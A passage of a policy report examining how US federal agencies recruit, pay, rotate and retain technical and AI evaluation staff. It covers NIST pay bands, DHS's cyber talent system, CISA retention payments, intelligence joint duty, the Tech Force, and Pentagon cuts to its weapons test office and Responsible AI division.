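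According to Cassady, who worked in NIST's personnel office, 61 per cent of employees believed in 1987 that the General Schedule limited their careers, but only 21 per cent believed this of the new system in 1989. The experiment was favoured by 47 per cent and opposed by 18 per cent, with 32 per cent undecided. Among supervisors, 59 per cent thought hiring had become quicker and more efficient, and 13 per cent disagreed. Performance appraisal attracted the most complaints, and NIST redesigned it for 1991. GAO criticised the outside contractor's evaluation of the first two years, but OPM defended it.

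OPM's later review reports that NIST kept high performers better than comparison sites did, and that its employees became less likely to leave over pay. It also reports that after eight years average salaries were about 10 per cent above comparable General Schedule salaries. The original plan was to keep pay costs within the limits of the old system, but NIST's managers chose to pay more to compete with industry. If retention did improve, the higher pay may explain more of the improvement than the bands do, so an agency that adopted the bands without raising pay could not count on the same result.

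The current pay cap limits how far NIST can still compete this way. In band IV, NIST could match the typical starting salary of $150,000 for graduates of one of the AI Scholars' degrees, but it could then raise that salary by only $47,200 over the rest of the employee's career unless the cap rises.

Performance pay also gives managers more power over people whose job is to report problems. In the worked example, an employee who gets raises of 2.4 per cent earns about $41,000 a year more by year 18 than one who gets 1 per cent. Automatic step raises partly protect a grade 13 tester from a manager who dislikes a finding, and pay bands remove that protection. Musell notes critics' broader worry that banding systems may not treat employees consistently. An evaluation office could reduce the risk by having someone with no stake in the tested system set testers' performance scores.

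Leaving a banded agency can be awkward too. OPM's review lists obstacles to moving between agencies as one drawback of separate pay systems. For example, a tester who earns $175,000 in band IV is paid well above the maximum for a grade 13 post elsewhere, and another agency may not regard the work as grade 14.

### Homeland Security's cyber talent system

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further by setting up a pay and hiring system without the ordinary grades. Congress authorised the Cybersecurity Talent Management System in 2014, and DHS launched it in November 2021. ITPro's *US gov initiative aims to attract 'world-class' cyber security talent* reported that DHS planned to screen applicants for skills they could demonstrate and to pay them competitively. In principle this suits AI testing, where a strong candidate may have an unusual degree or none, and the valuable skills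 change faster than official job descriptions. The system's regulation lists adapting to changes in cyber work and the job market among its purposes.

Applicants who pass several stages of assessment enter a "talent pool", from which DHS fills vacancies. One DHS recruitment notice included a job managing system testing and evaluation, so the system can cover evaluation staff as well as people who defend networks.

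Hiring started slowly. DHS had set a first-year target of 150, which Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) describes as expected offers rather than hires. Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022) found from internal documents that the department had hired four people with a month of the fiscal year left. It had hired 80 by April 2023. By June 2024, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot* (2024), DHS had made 345 offers and had 189 people working under the system.

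Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, admitted that DHS had taken too long to launch the system and that early hiring was slower than expected. The first hire took six months, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*. The department had to build new assessments and pay rules and fit them into each of its agencies. An office that simply adopts NIST's bands would avoid that work. The difference between 345 offers and 189 employees may include people who were waiting to start or had already left, so it does not show how many candidates refused.

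DHS does not appear to have published resignation rates for these employees or a comparison with cyber staff on the General Schedule. The counts measure recruitment, and there is no public evidence on whether skill-based pay keeps people from leaving.

The system has remained in use since the change of administration. In November 2025 the acting chief information officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Dustin Goetz, planned to use it more and praised its assessment as a sign that candidates were well qualified. Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025) still gave the 2024 figures of 345 and 189, and no newer count seems to be public. The regulation had not been repealed as of February 2026.

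Meanwhile, DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the talent system's first users, was losing staff. CISA helps defend federal networks and is unrelated to the AI testers at CAISI. MeriTalk's *Mullin* (2026) reported in June that CISA had 2,389 employees, down from about 3,300 in January 2025. The drop of roughly 900 was nearly five times the number of people working under the talent system across DHS in mid-2024. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that month that the department wanted to recruit about 600 people, although the administration's budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more posts.

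By late November CISA had added more than 200 staff and expected over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). It was still nearly 1,000 people short of its January 2025 staffing level. It is unclear how many recruits came through the talent system. Competitive pay did not keep the agency from shrinking, though it may help it rebuild.

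### Retention payments without records

CISA also paid specialists extra to stay. The programme dates from 2015 and was meant for people with valuable cyber skills who might otherwise leave for private companies. According to MeriTalk, eligible employees received a 10 per cent supplement based on the duties of their post, while others with unusual skills received 20 to 25 per cent.

In September 2025 the DHS inspector general published an audit prompted by a 2023 hotline complaint. CISA had spent more than $138 million on retention payments between fiscal 2020 and 2024. At least 240 recipients in its mission support office were ineligible, who each received between $21,000 and $25,000 a year, according to FEDmanager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA*. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025) added that CISA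 had made $1.4 million in back payments that the rules did not permit.

MeriTalk reported that most of the money had not gone to the right people, but these figures don't show that. If all 240 had received $25,000 in each of the five years, they would have received $30 million, or about 22 per cent of the spending. The share could be larger, because 240 is a minimum and the auditors also thought CISA had defined eligibility too loosely. It could also be smaller if some of the 240 were paid for only part of the period.

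The scale of the payments supports the complaint about loose targeting. CISA spent about $27.6 million a year on them. If the average payment was similar to what the ineligible staff received, between 1,100 and 1,300 people were paid. That is more than a third of the agency's workforce at the start of 2025, and few agencies could plausibly argue that so many of their employees were about to resign.

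This spending does not show whether the payments persuaded anyone to stay. The Record's *DHS inspector general* reported that CISA's personnel office had not kept records of who received the incentives and how much each person got. Without those records, auditors could not compare the recipients' resignation rate with that of similar employees who received nothing. The inspector general warned that mismanagement could itself lead the agency to lose cyber talent, but the audit did not measure how many people left because of it.

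Geller reports in *CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives* that CISA employees objected that the audit lacked context and might give the administration an excuse to end a programme they considered vital. They have a point, because payments to support staff who should not have received them do not prove that the programme was useless for engineers with the right skills. A 20 per cent supplement can bring a specialist's pay much closer to a private offer. But the recipients had an obvious interest in keeping the money, and in five years the agency had not collected the evidence that could have defended the programme.

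The inspector general made eight recommendations. CISA had carried out seven by the time TechRadar's *CISA blasted by US watchdog for wasting funds* reported on the audit, and the remaining one concerned recovering improper payments. By October 2026, CISA had also revised its policy to tie eligibility to an employee's occupation and performance rating, according to ExecutiveGov's *How DHS Is Growing Skilled Cyber, UxS, C-UxS Talent* (2026).

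The new rule could make it possible to test whether the payments reduce resignations. CISA could compare resignations before and after the change among people in eligible occupations and among colleagues with similar skills and ratings in ineligible ones. It would have to separate voluntary resignations from departures the government encouraged, because otherwise the 2025 cuts would hide any effect of an extra $25,000 a year.

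## Rotations and fixed-term tours for civilian specialists

Agencies can also fill specialist posts temporarily, either by borrowing career employees from other agencies or by hiring outsiders for fixed terms. Borrowed employees will want credit for their time away and a job to return to. Outsiders have no government career to protect but must find other work by the end of their term, perhaps at a company whose AI systems the office tests. The US intelligence agencies have lent staff to one another under formal rules since the 2000s. The US Tech Force, the Trump administration's main fixed-term programme for technologists, put its first recruits to work only in May 2026.

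### Joint duty for intelligence civilians

When Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, it told the director to copy the military's joint-duty system "to the extent practicable". According to *Creating a True Culture of Collaboration Through Civilian Joint Duty* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, an earlier voluntary scheme had failed because nothing enforced it.

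The new scheme relies on a rule that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set in *Intelligence Community Civilian Joint Duty Program* (2013), under which no civilian can rise above grade 15 without joint duty credit or a waiver. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Civilian Joint Duty Program Implementation Guidance* (2025) sets the current terms. Employees can apply from grade 11 upward. A rotation normally lasts two to three years, but twelve months within a three-year period is enough for credit if the employee's work is rated at least successful. Some organisations outside the intelligence agencies also qualify, so an analyst lent to an AI testing centre could plausibly earn credit there. From 2027, a candidate for senior rank should generally have done joint duty at grade 14 or above.

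Employees can also earn credit without a rotation, for example by taking a degree at the National Intelligence University or spending about six months in a combat zone. The director can exempt a senior post that needs rare technical skills or belongs to a specialist community found in only one agency. The head of a small AI testing team might well hold such a post. The exemption spares a technical expert two years of unrelated work, but it removes the expert's main career incentive to see how another agency tests its systems.

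Like the rule for future generals, this one does little for people who do not expect senior rank. For a grade 13 tester who wants to keep testing, for example, the terms of the return matter more.

### Coming back

When a rotation ends, the home agency must give the employee a job at or above the grade they hold at that point, including any promotion earned while away. The agency has to start discussing the return at least 180 days before the rotation ends. If it hasn't offered a suitable job by 90 days before the end, the employee can ask ODNI's personnel office for help. The guidance also directs that office to devise a process for people whose agency has no post for them. Employees therefore have a right to return, but it protects their grade and not the kind of work they do, so a tester could come back to a grade 14 job that involves no testing.

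The host agency supervises the employee and writes the performance evaluation. It has to use the home agency's format and meet its deadline, so that promotion panels do not receive a late or unfamiliar report. Having the host write the evaluation also gives a tester on loan some independence, because if the tester finds fault with a system the home agency built, the people who built it do not write that year's evaluation. They may still influence the tester's next job, since the home agency controls promotions and postings.

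The 2013 directive also promises, in terms loosely modelled on the military promise, that employees with credit "shall be considered for promotion at rates equivalent to or better than" colleagues without it. An agency could meet the literal wording by considering every returning employee and promoting none. *Intelligence Community Joint Duty Assignment Program*, the U.S. Army's early instructions for its own intelligence civilians, has "No Promotion Guarantee" in a heading.

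The comparison would be meaningless at senior level. People without credit cannot normally rise above grade 15, so those with credit will do better whatever the agency thinks of joint work. The useful test compares promotions at lower grades. If employees who return at grade 13 reach grade 14 as often as equally well-rated colleagues who stayed, the rotation has not hurt them.

ODNI collects some of the figures this would need. Agencies must report each year how many people they promoted during a rotation or in the first promotion cycle afterwards. But the minimum required data does not include how many rotating employees were eligible for promotion, or the promotion rate of employees who did not rotate. Thirty promotions would be a good result for 100 returning employees and probably a poor one for 300. ODNI does not appear to have published even the basic counts.

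Evidence on take-up is also thin. GAO's *Intelligence Community Personnel* (2012) found that every intelligence organisation except the Coast Guard's was taking part and that they generally thought the programme beneficial, although GAO wanted a clearer strategy and training requirements. But an agency can take part while sending very few people. An undated Army web page, U.S. Army's *Intelligence Community Civilian Joint Duty Program*, reports "thousands" of participants over ten years. The 2025 guidance sets minimum participation rates but states that the agencies are unlikely to reach them without more flexible working arrangements. Twelve years after the directive, apparently either the promotion rule had not produced enough volunteers by itself or managers were reluctant to let them go.

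In the defence act for fiscal 2013, Congress authorised a wider rotation scheme for civilians in agencies that deal with national and homeland security. There seems to be no public account of how many people took part or how their careers went, so the scheme provides no evidence on return rights.

### Two years in the Tech Force

The Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, recruits mainly early-career software engineers, data scientists and other technologists to work in federal agencies for up to two years. According to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025), OPM's director, Scott Kupor, expected most recruits to start at grade 13 or 14 and earn between about $130,000 and $195,000. The AI Scholars could expect industry starting salaries in the same range, so a young engineer may give up little pay by joining.

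Kupor wanted 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026. About ten people were at work at agencies in May, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. By mid-November there were about 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), and OPM still expected to reach its goal. OPM had sent agencies the names of more than 700 vetted candidates by mid-April, so a shortage of applicants did not cause the delay. An Energy Department official blamed slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval scheme for cloud services, blamed the hiring preference for veterans and was temporarily placed on leave after saying so.

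*US Tech Force*, an analysis by the law and AI research institute LawAI, anticipated some of this trouble. OPM chooses the candidates, but each agency has to hire, clear and pay for its own fellows. The Presidential Management Fellows, an older programme for graduates, worked similarly, and in its last ten years about half the finalists never got a federal job.

The Pentagon launched its own branch, War Force, in mid-2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon, OPM Launch War Force Initiative to Recruit Tech Talent* gives a salary range of $125,776 to $197,200 and a term of two years, extendable to four. Recruits work with military units, building and installing software, including AI. The Defense Department hoped to attract hundreds of applicants but does not appear to have said how many it hired. Military Times' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026) reports that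 the department's civilian workforce shrank from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, and that it lost about 7,600 IT staff, of whom even 500 recruits would replace less than 7 per cent.

Neither programme is mainly about evaluation. LawAI points out that the Tech Force's list of typical projects leaves out testing AI models. It says this work would fit the programme's aims and might attract better applicants, because government testers can do national security work that companies cannot offer. The two programmes show how fixed terms work for technologists in general, but provide no direct evidence on how well short-term staff test AI.

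### What companies have promised

Most Tech Force fellows have no employer holding a job for them. The programme's partner companies, which include OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, have agreed to consider former fellows for jobs. Euronews (2025) reported that Kupor acknowledged the companies had made no firm hiring commitments.

Experienced managers on loan from the companies are in a better position. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech* that OPM planned to borrow about 100 of them. They take unpaid leave from their employers, which ordinarily means they have a job to return to, and they can keep shares they have earned but not yet received. The Justice Department's lawyers approved that arrangement. In May 2026, the first manager was about to start and a little over 15 more were in the pipeline. Nominees can instead resign from their companies,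 but they then have no job to return to unless they negotiate one.

The shares solve a recruitment problem but create a conflict of interest for a testing office. Federal employees may not act on matters in which they have a financial interest, so a manager who still holds shares in an AI company would probably have to stay out of tests of that company's models, which the manager understands best.

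### How many fellows stay

After two years, a Tech Force fellow may apply for a permanent government job, but the programme does not provide one. Fellows benefit little from tenure protection during that time because they are in the excepted service, where the usual trial period lasts as long as the job. A fixed term can also be cut short. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* cites a WIRED report that the mass dismissals of February 2025 included Presidential Innovation Fellows, experienced technologists who join the government for one year.

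No Tech Force fellow will complete two years until 2028, so the closest evidence comes from the U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists that began in 2022. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs it, reported that 97 per cent of the first class stayed for the full two years and 95 per cent of graduates planned to move into career posts. Later in 2024, GSA said that 95 per cent had remained in government.

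That high rate shows that a fixed term need not drive people out. But the class was small. GSA had recruited just over 80 people in its first two classes combined, so each departure would have changed the percentage by about two points. The figure also covers only where people went immediately after graduation. Some of those who took new posts in mid-2024 may still have been on probation when the mass dismissals began in early 2025, and GSA does not appear to have published a later count.

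Outcomes were more mixed for the next large class, whose 71 fellows graduated in July 2026 and made it the largest so far. Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026) reports that some were staying in government while others were leaving for companies. Without a percentage, we can't tell how much retention fell. This class had served through the 2025 cuts, which might have discouraged many of them from a federal career.

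Another reason to expect fewer Tech Force fellows to stay is that GSA presented the Digital Corps as a way into the career civil service, while Kupor said in interview remarks published by OPM that many Tech Force participants would probably go to the private sector after two years. In the same interview, Kupor also wanted technical talent to be "resident in government long term". Both outcomes are possible only if a good share of each class stays or returns later.

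LawAI suggests making this easier through non-competitive eligibility, which lets an agency hire a qualified person into the competitive service without an open competition. The White House could grant it to former fellows by executive order, as it has for Peace Corps volunteers. Three years of eligibility would let someone work in industry and then come back. A House bill would create a faster route from tech fellowships to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Neither measure would guarantee anyone a post, but both would remove months of waiting in which a good candidate could accept another offer.

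### Whether short tours suit AI testing

Supporters of short tours argue that a lifelong career is a poor offer for a young engineer. Kupor, quoted in Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026), called it the "worst pitch I've ever heard" for people under 30, who make up only 7 per cent of the federal workforce. Kupor also thinks it dishonest to promise permanence when an organisation's needs keep changing. The U.S. DOGE Service recruits technologists for two-year tours that they can usually renew once. Its acting head, Amy Gleason, says that after four years in government people no longer bring a private-sector perspective.

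The argument has some force in AI. An engineer who trained models at a company last year knows things about them that a tester who left industry ten years ago may not. Short tours also attract people who would never consider a federal career. But Gleason's four-year limit is a guess. A tester who works on every new model may keep up with the field better than a company engineer who spends the same years on one product.

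Short tours leave an office with less experienced staff. Suppose an office has 20 testers who each need six months to learn the work. If they all leave after two years, the office has to replace ten a year, and a quarter of its staff are still learning at any time. Renewing every tour for another two years halves both figures. If only 5 per cent leave each year, roughly the rate for top-rated professionals at the Navy's banded laboratories, the office replaces one person a year and almost everyone knows the job. When everyone leaves after two years, nobody remembers how the office tested models three years ago, or which of a company's past assurances turned out to be wrong.

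Critics of the Tech Force have made the same complaint about government technology generally. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration's Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent* that the administration had spent a year forcing out thousands of technologists and losing what they knew. Many federal employees live in Virginia, but the numbers support his complaint. By June 2026 the government had lost about 16,700 IT staff on net, more than thirty times the number of Tech Force fellows at work in November. A former AI engineer at the Department of Homeland Security, whose team the administration had dismantled, warned in FedScoop's *How to make Tech Force work* that the programme could become "innovation theater" if fellows did not work on real projects.

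Evaluation staff may also hope to work next for a company whose models they test. A tester with eight months left may have to report that a partner company's model is unsafe while hoping for a job there. US law bars officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating for a job, but it does not cover a tester who only expects to apply next year. Even without acting corruptly, that tester may soften a sentence or leave a doubtful result out of the report.

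Permanent staff can be hired away too, and some surely hope to work for the same companies, but they can offend a company and still have a job. A fellow with a good chance of a permanent post would be in much the same position, so an assured route into government is more valuable for testers than for people who build websites. If officials staff CAISI through tours of duty, as some of them want to, they could also have a permanent employee approve each finding, provided there are enough permanent employees who understand the tests.

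## Cuts and vacancies in the Pentagon's testing and responsible AI offices

The Pentagon has long had an office of permanent staff who can tell Congress that a weapon does not work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished most of its civilian posts with a single order, without having to show that anyone there had performed poorly. At the much smaller Pentagon division that guides the responsible use of AI, seven of the ten posts were empty in early 2026. Neither fair promotion boards nor a rule requiring cause for dismissal would have prevented these losses.

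### An independent office with ordinary employees

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. Operational testing checks whether a weapon works for ordinary troops in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing checks how well it destroys targets or survives being hit. The military services buy most weapons and want their programmes to succeed, so Congress put oversight of testing outside their control. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the two armed services committees trace the testing office's origins to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests.

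The lawmakers quote the main legal safeguard for the office's findings. If the director's report to Congress is classified or restricted, the director must submit an unclassified version at the same time. Members should therefore be able to discuss a bad test result openly.

The law gives much less protection to the people who write the reports. It sets no minimum number of staff, and the office's civilians have only the ordinary tenure protection, which does not cover layoffs. Congress set a promotion target for acquisition officers, including testers, in 1990, but it did not apply to civilians.

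### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require or that other offices duplicated. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, removed all but one of its Senior Executive Service posts and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and wrote that the changes would "improve the lethality, readiness, and efficiency of our Armed Forces".

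The office's legal duties did not change. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, a news report from the time reposted by Navy CRF, quotes Hegseth's instruction that the new acting head, Carroll Quade, keep the office in compliance with the statute. Quade had to do this with about a quarter of the authorised civilian staff.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the civilian posts down by area.

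| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

These figures start from 89 posts instead of 126, and the other 37 may have belonged to units that the reorganisation abolished. Cutting the office to 30 removed about two-thirds of its civilian posts counting from 89, or three-quarters counting from 126. The department restored 15 posts within months, which suggests that 30 had been too few. Cyber and space recovered most, while land warfare still had only about a quarter of its former posts.

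Civilian salaries can explain only a small part of the projected savings. Abolishing the 96 posts would save $24 million a year even if each cost $250,000 with benefits. Most of the $300 million must have come from contracts and other spending, which job protections for civil servants would not cover. The main contractor was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that supplied analysts and managed the office's test data. In August 2026 the lawmakers were still asking Hegseth who had calculated the savings and what analysis had led to the cuts.

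Hegseth argues more broadly that slow purchasing is itself dangerous. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a November 2025 speech. In other words, the Pentagon should accept a greater chance of buying a flawed weapon so that troops do not have to wait years for a better one. This is a reasonable argument for shorter tests or fewer rounds of approval, but a weaker one for having fewer testers. The lawmakers' letter notes that GAO had identified early involvement of testers as one of the practices that help deliver useful weapons on time. An office with fewer people has less time to join a programme at the start.

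### More weapons for each remaining tester

GAO audited the reorganisation between January and June 2026. According to GAO's summary, the office's action officers, who assess individual weapons programmes, said the cuts had left them with more programmes, programmes in areas they did not know well, or both. They had particular gaps in electronic warfare. The end of the support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and a loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

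The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw also fell. It had ranged from 237 to 266 in fiscal 2021 to 2024, then dropped from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes came off the list because testing had finished or the services had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The drop of 92 therefore does not measure the effect of the staff cuts.

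Even with the shorter list, each person had more work. The four warfare areas had 62 civilian posts in May 2025, one for every four programmes on the earlier list. In June they had 17, one for every ten programmes on the shorter list, and by January 2026 they had 28, one for every six. These ratios exclude military staff and count a rifle sight and a bomber as equal work, but they support what the action officers told GAO.

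Losing its senior posts also weakened the office. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, which gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the military services. They had also kept the office running when administrations and directors changed. Grade 15 action officers with no supervisory authority took over as deputies on top of their existing work. The current director told GAO that he was trying to make the new deputy jobs supervisory, though still at grade 15.

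GAO reported that, in February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" rapid acquisition pathway, which lets the services develop and field weapons without some of the usual steps. Action officers feared that the services could use the pathway to avoid tests that the law requires for conventional programmes. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these efforts. But the office's formal mandate does not cover the pathway, and without a comparable figure from before the order, it is unclear how much the cuts reduced coverage.

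GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a weapon where this had happened. Its evidence about the effects comes largely from the remaining staff, who would benefit from having more colleagues but are also best placed to know which tests nobody is watching. Direct evidence will take longer to emerge, because a fault that testers miss may go unnoticed until troops use the weapon.

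The protection for reports has also proved less secure. According to the lawmakers, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its public website by 31 July 2026. The passage of law they quote requires an unclassified version for Congress, so taking the reports off the website does not plainly break it.

### What happened to AI testing

The effect of the cuts on AI testing is hard to determine. The closest thing to direct evidence of a loss is a Defense News report that one of the two directorates the office abolished had handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The office does not appear to have published how many programmes on its oversight list use AI, or how many of the programmes it dropped from the list did.

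The growth of the rapid pathway may matter more for AI than for other technology. The department's January 2026 AI strategy stresses speed, so its AI projects could be more likely than ships or tanks to use a fast acquisition pathway. If so, the office would see a smaller share of AI projects than of conventional weapons. The department already keeps a list of its AI projects, so it should be able to count AI systems by acquisition pathway, which would show whether this is happening.

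### Seven empty posts out of ten

The Responsible AI Division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Officials told GAO that the division's task is to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, so that the forces adopt it faster. Responsible AI is the department's name for its approach to keeping AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that the department turned that approach into 64 planned actions in 2022 and divided them among its organisations.

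The department authorised ten posts for the division in 2023. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that only three were filled in February 2026 and that 29 of the 64 actions were still incomplete in April. Officials expected the other seven posts to stay vacant while the AI office was restructuring. It is unclear how many of those seven had ever been filled.

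Tenure protection lets staff appeal a dismissal, but a hiring freeze or a slow reorganisation can shrink an evaluation office without dismissing anyone. Vacancies also attract less attention than layoffs. Senator Jack Reed publicly protested against Hegseth's order for the test office when it was announced, whereas the division's vacancies came to light through an audit that the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested partly for other reasons.

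The division's size matters because other parts of the department depend on its advice. They had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, or 126 for each of the division's three staff. The services and defence agencies do most of the testing, but the division runs the council where they compare problems. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Four organisations told GAO that during the gap they had difficulties that joint discussion could have eased.

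GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, including systems that pick out targets and process surveillance. Most had taken at least first steps towards the department's principles. But according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Officials said better access to people who knew the guidelines would help.

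The survey does not prove that the vacancies caused these problems. GAO chose ten projects out of hundreds, some were at an early stage, and there are no earlier survey results for comparison. The division's staffing also cannot fully explain the 29 unfinished actions, because many belonged to other organisations. The gap in council meetings is better evidence, since the division was responsible for running the council, but a change of priorities could have stopped the meetings even in a fully staffed office.

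The AI office was losing influence at the same time. It had reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this would bury its work. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy chief, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move helped the office deliver AI more quickly. The office also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, and an official told DefenseScoop that this had little effect because every other directorate had technical staff. Both arguments concern building and delivering AI, but the move also placed the Responsible AI Division inside an organisation whose main task is developing technology.

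In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's AI strategy that month also redefined responsible AI and added that the department should use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A rule preserving the division's ten posts would not have protected their original purpose.

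GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, eight days after the report. Its officials' expectation that the vacancies would remain is better evidence of its intentions than inaction over so short a period.

### Staff whom the department cannot count

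Outside these two offices, Congress would struggle to protect AI evaluation staff because the Pentagon does not know who all of them are. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier report with the same main title, found that the department could not fully identify its AI workers or the posts that need AI skills. The department had described the kinds of work involved and listed some relevant occupations, such as computer scientist, but had not put anyone in charge of the next step, marking the relevant posts in its personnel databases.

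Occupation alone is too broad a basis for protection. A computer scientist who tests targeting software may have the same job title as one who maintains a payroll system, and a ban on laying off computer scientists would protect both. Federal News Network (2026) reports that the department lost nearly 93,000 civilian employees between December 2024 and March 2026. Because of the missing codes, nobody can say how many of them tested AI, or whether testers left at a higher rate than their colleagues.

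The department promised in August 2024 to code its AI roles by September 2026 and to finish identifying the workforce by March 2027, although it said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. In October 2026 GAO's recommendations were still open, and GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act. The September 2026 deadline has passed, and the department does not appear to have announced meeting it.

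If a code protected people from layoffs, managers would have a reason to assign it to staff who do little AI work, much as CISA paid retention money to ineligible employees. A hostile leadership could also use the codes to find people it wanted to remove. But without a way to count AI testers, neither Congress nor the department can tell whether a protection is working.

Congress could avoid the problem by naming the offices it protects, since the test office's staff are easy to identify, but the law would also have to cover any successor that took over an office's work. Otherwise the protection could lapse when the department renamed or divided the office. The Pentagon often reorganises its AI offices. The present one replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022 and moved down the hierarchy three years later.

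### Whose jobs Congress has tried to protect

The law already bars the defence secretary from reducing the civilian workforce without an appropriate analysis of the effects. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that GAO concluded the department had no plan to review the effects of its recent cuts. Defense One (2026) reports that at least three of the 28 defence organisations facing cuts in the fiscal 2026 budget request had not given Congress the required explanation. A duty to analyse cuts gives employees little protection if the department can lay them off first and face an auditor's criticism a year later.

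After the test office cuts, Congress required the secretary, in the fiscal 2026 defence act, to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The lawmakers argue in their letter that the department is not meeting this requirement. The rule addresses the right problem, because a tester's job depends on the budget, but the secretary who ordered the cuts also decides how much is enough. Congress separately gave the office 60 days from the passage of a 2026 spending law to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not reported by May.

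The same defence act gave stronger protection to Navy shipyard workers. It bans layoffs and hiring freezes at the shipyards, according to *Senate Passes NDAA Without DOD Worker's Union Rights*, an article by IFPTE, a union of professional and technical employees. Congress dropped a broader measure that would have restored collective bargaining for defence civilians. Defense One's *Provision to protect DOD civilians' union rights stripped from NDAA* (2025) attributes the removal to Senate Republicans' reluctance to clash with President Trump.

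The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would extend the layoff bans to teachers and other staff at the department's schools, child care workers and health care workers, as well as shipyard employees. The department could still dismiss them for poor performance or misconduct. The bill would also ban hiring freezes at shipyards, other government-owned industrial sites, and public safety and fire services. Evaluation staff are not among the named groups.

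Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a copy of the Senate's version, also has a shipyard ban and a section on "certain" other layoffs and hiring freezes, whose title does not name the groups it covers. Another section deals with probation for civilians at Cyber Command, and another would require the department to notify Congress of some workforce changes. None of the section titles in the bill's civilian personnel chapter mentions testing or AI evaluation.

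The groups in the House bill are easy to identify by workplace or occupation, and many provide services whose loss voters would quickly notice. Leaving evaluation staff off the list could make them more vulnerable than having no list. If the department wanted to cut 10 per cent of its civilian staff and Congress exempted groups that make up 30 per cent of them, it would have to cut about 14 per cent of the rest to reach the same total.

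A ban that covered the test office would have stopped the 2025 layoffs, or at least made them unlawful. It would not have kept the contractors, and the department might still have replaced departing senior executives with lower-ranking deputies. A ban on hiring freezes would remove one obstacle to filling posts in the Responsible AI Division, but it would not oblige anyone to recruit. A minimum number of filled posts would address the vacancies more directly, but managers could meet it with unqualified people. GAO made no formal recommendation on the test office's staffing, but it asked lawmakers to consider whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts, and whether the law should explicitly require oversight of rapid acquisition.

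The House bill would create a database of the acquisition workforce, including skills, vacancies and hiring difficulties. Weapons testers could appear in it because the 1990 law treats testing as acquisition work. The database would not identify AI specialists, however, unless the department also finished coding their roles.

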